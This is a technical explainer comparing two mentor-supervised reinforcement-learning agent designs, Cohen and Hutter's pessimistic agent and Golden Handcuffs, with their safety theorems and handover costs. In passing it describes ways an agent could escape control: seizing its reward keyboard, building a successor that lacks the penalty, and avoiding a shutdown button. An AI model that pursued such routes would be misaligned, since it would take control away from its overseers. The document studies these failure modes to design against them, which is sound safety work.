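An imitator is unlikely to do a job much better than the person it copies. A reward maximizer could do better, but it may have to try things that nobody has tried, and some of those may be disastrous. A designer can guard against this by making the agent expect the worst of anything new, so that it leaves those decisions to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter designed such an agent in 2020, and Ebtekar and Cohen designed another, called Golden Handcuffs, in April 2026. Both agents have safety theorems that apply from the first step.

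### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its world-models by current weight and takes them from the top until they hold more than a share $b$ of the total. (The paper calls this share $\beta$, the same letter as BoMAI's memory penalty.) Write $\mathcal M^b_t$ for this set. The agent values each plan by the model in the set that expects the least reward from it, and follows the plan with the best worst case:

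$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^b_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

In the earlier two-button example, a MAP planner could press the untried red button because its leading hypothesis predicted a reward of 1. A pessimistic agent that also keeps the rival hypothesis in its set expects at most 0.1 from red, so it presses green.

Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism could also stop an agent from seizing control of its reward. Like the guardrail with a top set, a pessimistic agent can keep both a model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction and one in which reward depends on which keys are pressed on a certain keyboard. The agent then expects no more reward from taking over the keyboard than the first model predicts, which is presumably little. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they say we should take the worrying argument more seriously than the reassuring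 one.

A pessimistic agent avoids exploring, so it needs a mentor to show it what works. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs, then calculates what the mentor would earn if both were true. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero. The operators must keep every real reward above some fixed positive amount, so the agent never receives zero reward, though it may consider it possible.

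### Safe from the start, useful eventually

In the safety theorem, an event $E$ is a set of histories that each end with an action, and $E$ happens when an action completes one of these histories. Examples include the first press of a red button and the fifth press within a minute. A program must be able to recognize $E$ within certain limits on time and memory.

The theorem states that, with probability at least

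$$1-\frac{1-b}{c_E\,w_\mu},$$

the agent never takes an action that makes $E$ happen for the first time. If $E$ ever happens, the mentor caused it first.

To prove this, Cohen and Hutter consider a model $\mu_E$ that copies the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the two models give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays at $c_E$. By Ville's inequality, the posterior weight of $\mu$ always stays above $\delta w_\mu$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case, the posterior weight of $\mu_E$ stays above $c_E\,\delta w_\mu$ until $E$ happens.

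If that floor is at least $1-b$, all the other models together weigh less than $b$, so the agent can't complete its set without including $\mu_E$. Any plan whose next action causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers another plan if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise the mentor acts. Setting $\delta=(1-b)/(c_E w_\mu)$ gives the theorem.

The designer doesn't need to define $E$, because a high enough $b$ covers every event whose $c_E$ is large enough. But $b$ has to be extremely close to 1. If $w_\mu=2^{-1000}$ and $c_E=2^{-40}$, a 99% guarantee requires $1-b$ to be about $8.5\times10^{-316}$.

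The performance results hold only in the limit. With probability one, the agent's own policy eventually earns at least about as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. The proof shows that all the models in the top set eventually predict correctly, but it doesn't show when this happens. People therefore have to wait an unknown time for the agent to become useful, rather than for it to become safe, as with BoMAI.

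The second result shows that the probability of Cohen and Hutter's agent asking its mentor tends to zero. That probability can fall so slowly that the agent never stops asking. The theorem is therefore weaker than Rohin Shah's summary, in a comment on the forum post announcing the agent, that it asks only finitely many times.

### How much pessimism can an agent afford?

Cohen admitted in the same post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never learn to be particularly superhuman. Shah doubted that any method that ignores what people value could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

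Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would often beat a human mentor, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. That may be true, but the safety theorem needs far more pessimism than 99%. In the example above, $b=0.99$ makes the theorem's lower bound on the probability of safety negative, so it guarantees nothing.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how much the 315 nines would make the agent rely on the mentor. Reaching step one million is also an unprecedented event. Suppose the prior gives shorter programs more weight. Then, for any step $T$, the list includes a model that copies $\mu$ until step $T$ and predicts zero reward after that, whatever the agent does. As before, its weight is about $2^{-K(T)}$ times that of $\mu$. If this model is in the top set at step $T$, every plan has a worst-case value of zero, so the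 mentor acts.

Once $\mu$ holds most of the weight, this happens whenever $K(T)$ is below about 1,046 bits, ignoring a constant. Describing any number up to $2^{1000}$ takes at most about 1,020 bits. The mentor would therefore keep choosing every action until about step $10^{301}$, and the agent would be safe because it would not be acting.

As a partial remedy, Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor choose the first $N$ actions and then using the agent's beliefs as a new prior, in which $\mu$ might have a large weight. If that weight were 1/2, the same guarantee would require $1-b$ to be only as small as about $5\times10^{-15}$. By the same rough estimate, the mentor would still act for about a hundred billion steps. The designer also can't check how much weight $\mu$ has gained.

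### The agent can leave the last step to the mentor

Cohen and Hutter use their theorem to show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program can recognize such actions within the limits. They also found a counterexample to the idea that enough pessimism would make the agent indistinguishable from the mentor.

In this example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Suppose an observer is trying to tell whether the choices come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads. With probability one, the observer eventually becomes 99% certain of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that certain.

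The safety theorem doesn't rule out this outcome, because the mentor may take the last step in a situation that the agent created. The observer becoming 99% certain is a simple event, so if $b$ is high enough to cover it, the agent probably never makes the choice that completes it. Since the event still happens, the mentor must usually make that choice. The agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to 99% certainty, and then the mentor takes over and happens to pick heads.

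Cohen made a related distinction in his post about Cohen and Hutter's agent. The theorem covers actions that cause $E$ immediately, such as pressing a detonator, but doesn't automatically cover actions that cause it later, such as lighting a long fuse. It can cover these if the event is defined as "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to $E$". But a program may need far more computation to recognize that event than to recognize $E$, so the event may fall outside the limits.

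### The imagined penalty in Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent plans with the whole mixture $\xi$ instead of a worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent never receives this reward, but if it assigns even a tiny probability to a new scheme leading to $-L$, the expected loss can outweigh anything it might gain from the scheme.

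The part of the agent that maximizes expected reward is the optimizing policy. It plans as if no mentor will ever take over. Before each action, the agent calculates the best value it can expect, discounted and scaled as before, so that a reward of $-L$ forever has a value of $-L$. If

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t})\le -1,$$

a mentor acts instead. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on and expects at most 1 otherwise, its value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. The handover therefore happens whenever $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L=2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$, a doubt of two in a quadrillion is enough. Such doubts can last a very long time, because confidence that something will never happen grows so slowly under a universal prior.

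Mentors also take over at random to show the agent other ways of behaving. In Ebtekar and Cohen's settings, a takeover begins at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts about $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, their bound allows takeovers to occupy up to about half of the first billion steps, but only 7% of the first trillion.

### Measuring novelty by where a program can stop

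Ebtekar and Cohen determine when the optimizing policy must hand over to the mentor by measuring how new the situation is. Their measure is stopping complexity, the amount of information a program needs to stop at a given point while reading a sequence. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced the idea in *Universal probability-free prediction*. They describe a law of nature by the sequences of observations that would refute it. No such sequence is the beginning of another, so a history can refute each law only once.

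*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver. Telling her to take the $N$th exit requires about $\log_2 N$ bits. "The first exit after the first bridge" is equally long however far away the bridge is. But "the last exit before the bridge" doesn't count as a description, because she can't know that an exit is the last one when she reaches it. For the same reason, the last safe action before a disaster has a short description only if a short program can predict the disaster.

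Ebtekar and Cohen write $K_{\text{stop}}(h)$ for the length of the shortest program that reads the history $h$ and stops exactly at its end. They also define the stopping probability, which includes every such program $p$:

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h)=\sum_{p\ \text{stops exactly after}\ h}2^{-|p|}.$$

This is the probability that a program written by tossing coins would stop at this point in the history. It is at least $2^{-K_{\text{stop}}(h)}$.

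A short program can identify the first time a simple event $E$ happens by reading the history, checking for $E$ after each action and stopping when $E$ occurs. If $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognizes $E$, the stopping complexity of that moment is at most $K(E)$ plus a constant. To stop at the $n$th occurrence, the program must also contain $n$, which adds about $K(n)$ bits.

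### Why a mentor must go first

The universal prior is equivalent to running a universal machine on random bits. Ebtekar and Cohen consider the case where those bits begin with a fixed program of $g$ bits, which happens with probability $2^{-g}$. This program splits the remaining random bits into two programs. The first is an ordinary world-model, which produces observations and rewards. The second only reads the history and may stop. The agent sees what the world-model produces until the second program stops, after which every reward is $-L$.

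The second program is random and independent of the first, so it stops exactly at the end of the current history $h$ with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. The total prior probability of seeing $h$ and then receiving $-L$ forever is therefore at least

$$2^{-g}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h)\,P_\xi(h).$$

Dividing by $P_\xi(h)$, the probability of seeing $h$ at all, shows that the agent gives a probability of at least $2^{-g}M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ to receiving $-L$ from now on. This means that

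$$V^*_\xi(h)\ \le\ 1-(L+1)\,2^{-g}M_{\text{stop}}(h).$$

If $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ is at least $2^{g+1}/(L+1)$, the value is at most $-1$ and a mentor acts.

The same calculation works if $h$ includes the action that the optimizing policy is about to take. The policy acts only when its best available value is above $-1$, and the action it chooses has that value. The history ending with this action therefore has a stopping probability below $2^{g+1}/(L+1)$.

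An action that causes a simple event for the first time has a high stopping probability. Combining this with the bound on stopping complexity gives the corollary that if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the event, the optimizing policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does.

This guarantee is stronger than the earlier ones because it holds on every history, not just with high probability, and has no waiting time. The true environment does not appear in the proof, so the guarantee doesn't depend on $w_\mu$ and would hold even if $\mu$ were missing from the agent's list.

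### What the handovers cost

The true environment does matter for how often a mentor has to act. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, as long as no real reward is ever negative, the expected number of steps at which $V^*_\xi\le-1$ is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1{w_\mu}.$$

The proof applies an earlier bound on the probabilities the agent assigns to an event that never happens, in this case a negative reward. The agent's value can fall to $-1$ only if the discounted average of its probabilities of a negative reward is at least $1/L$. If the value fell that low too many times, those probabilities would add up to more than the bound allows.

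With $L=2^{50}$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w_\mu=2^{-1000}$, the bound is about $8\times10^{19}$ steps, or about 2.5 million years at a million steps per second. Each extra bit in the description of the events to be covered doubles $L$ and therefore the bound.

The agent may need the mentor far less than this limit allows, but the corollary also implies a minimum. "It is now step $t$" is a simple event that happens only once, so a mentor must act at every step whose number has a short enough description. If $C$ is 10 bits and $L=2^{50}$, this includes every step with $K(t)$ up to 40 bits, or roughly the first billion steps. The agent is therefore safe at first mostly because the mentor is choosing the actions.

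Novelty alone can also force only a limited number of handovers. The stopping probabilities at the points of a single history add up to at most 1, so at most $(L+1)/2^{g+1}$ points can reach the threshold. If $g$ is 10, this is about $5\times10^{11}$. The published bound is much larger and also includes handovers for other reasons.

### Protection fades with repetition

When an event has happened many times, it is no longer new and its next occurrence takes more bits to describe. If the optimizing policy causes the $n$th occurrence of $E$, then

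$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1)\ >\ L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

Suppose $L=2^{50}$ and $K(E)+C=40$. The right-hand side is then $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The left-hand side is about 1,019 for $n=37$ and about 1,061 for $n=38$. Mentors must therefore cause the first 37 occurrences of $E$, and the optimizing policy may cause it from the 38th on.

| $K(E)+C$, in bits, with $L=2^{50}$ | First occurrence that the optimizing policy may cause |
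|---|---|
| 51 or more | 1st |
| 50 | 2nd |
| 45 | 5th |
| 40 | 38th |
| 30 | about the 6,500th |

This seems right for harmless events, which the agent should eventually be able to cause without help. It is more worrying if the mentors cause an event only when conditions make it safe. For example, they might switch off an alarm 37 times while nobody is in the building. The theorem would then allow the agent to switch it off when the building is full, unless "switching off the alarm with people inside" is also a simple enough event.

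### Which events are simple enough?

Forty bits is five characters of ordinary computer text, and the constant $C$ uses up some of it. The rest might be enough to describe a particular button or output, but hardly "an action that will kill many people". To recognize such an action before its effects appear, a program has to predict the effects, so it may have to contain much of what a good world-model contains. If this takes 1,000 bits, $L$ must be at least $2^{1000}$, and the bound on handovers rises to about $7\times10^{305}$ steps. The guarantee does not depend on $w_\mu$, but a complicated world makes $K(E)$ large for events like these.

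A program can recognize some disasters more easily after they have happened, for instance from a camera image. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent hands control to a mentor as soon as it detects such an event, and the mentor can then shut the agent down. This could limit the damage from a spreading fire, but not harm that is already irreversible.

If the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would ever take" is a simple event. With a large enough $L$, the optimizing policy then never takes such an action. A human mentor probably has no short description, so this stronger result mostly applies to simple, hand-written safety policies.

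The theorem also rules out good events. If $L$ were large enough to cover events that take several hundred bits to describe, the agent might be unable to give the first formal proof of a famous conjecture, because a short program can check whether a proof is valid. Someone would have to find a mentor who could prove it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

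### Mentors, successors and computation

A mentor who would never cause a disaster when acting alone may still face one after the agent has acted for a while, as the coin example showed. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' earlier actions. For example, a mentor who takes control of a car just before it goes over a cliff may have no safe action left.

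The agent might also build a successor that lacks the imagined penalty. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. If building a successor is a simple enough event, the corollary prevents the optimizing policy from being the first to do it. But a successor might have no short description, and Ebtekar and Cohen list this as an unsolved problem.

Golden Handcuffs suggests that its handover to a mentor would be more robust than an ordinary shutdown button. An agent that plans as if the button does nothing has no reason to protect it, and might try to avoid the losses it suffers when people act as if the button works. The Golden Handcuffs agent hands over because of its own pessimism, so nobody outside has to notice the danger and press a button.

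No computer can run Golden Handcuffs, because its value calculation covers every computable hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter limit the computing time and memory of their models and give an algorithm that approximates their agent, but the algorithm is practical only for very simple sets of models. In the post about that agent, Cohen suggests that an adversary could stand in for the worst case by searching for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad.

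Ebtekar and Cohen hope to adapt neural networks, which may already approximate inference with a universal prior. The approximation would be hard to check because, with $L=2^{50}$, the network would have to get probabilities of around $10^{-15}$ roughly right, and no realistic test would contain events that rare.

### Comparing the two agents

| | Pessimistic agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs (2026) |
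|---|---|---|
| How it plans | Best worst case over its top models | Best average over all models, some of which predict $-L$ |
| When a mentor acts | When the mentor seems likely to earn more, or the worst case is zero | When the expected value is at most $-1$, and at random with falling probability |
| Chance that it causes a covered event first | At most $(1-b)/(c_E w_\mu)$ | Zero |
| Must the true environment be on the list for safety? | Yes | No |
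| Limit on handovers | Probability tends to zero, with no rate | $L\ln(1/w_\mu)/(1-\gamma)$ for safety, plus the random periods |
| Performance | At least about as good as the mentor in the limit | Finite-time regret bound against the best mentor |

Golden Handcuffs is the better design on nearly every row. Its main practical advantage is that the designer can choose $L$ without guessing $w_\mu$, whereas the 2020 agent needs a more extreme $b$ for a more complicated world. A wrong guess about $w_\mu$ could make the 2020 agent's guarantee worthless, but for Golden Handcuffs it would only change how long the mentors might have to work, and only logarithmically. Both agents still make early behaviour safe by leaving most of it to a mentor.

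Other designs recognize new situations without an uncomputable measure. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses the distance to earlier queries, which is much easier to calculate, but dangerous situations have to be far from safe ones under that distance. Regret here means a lower chance of surviving the whole run, so the agent's total regret has to shrink towards zero as runs get longer. This is more demanding than the usual goal for learning algorithms, which is for total regret to grow more slowly than time.

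The agent in Golden Handcuffs asks its mentor less and less often, even without Plaut and colleagues' assumption that the mentor's policy is easy to learn. The paper avoids their dilemma between constant questions and near-certain catastrophe by giving a weaker guarantee, which doesn't cover catastrophes that take too many bits to describe.
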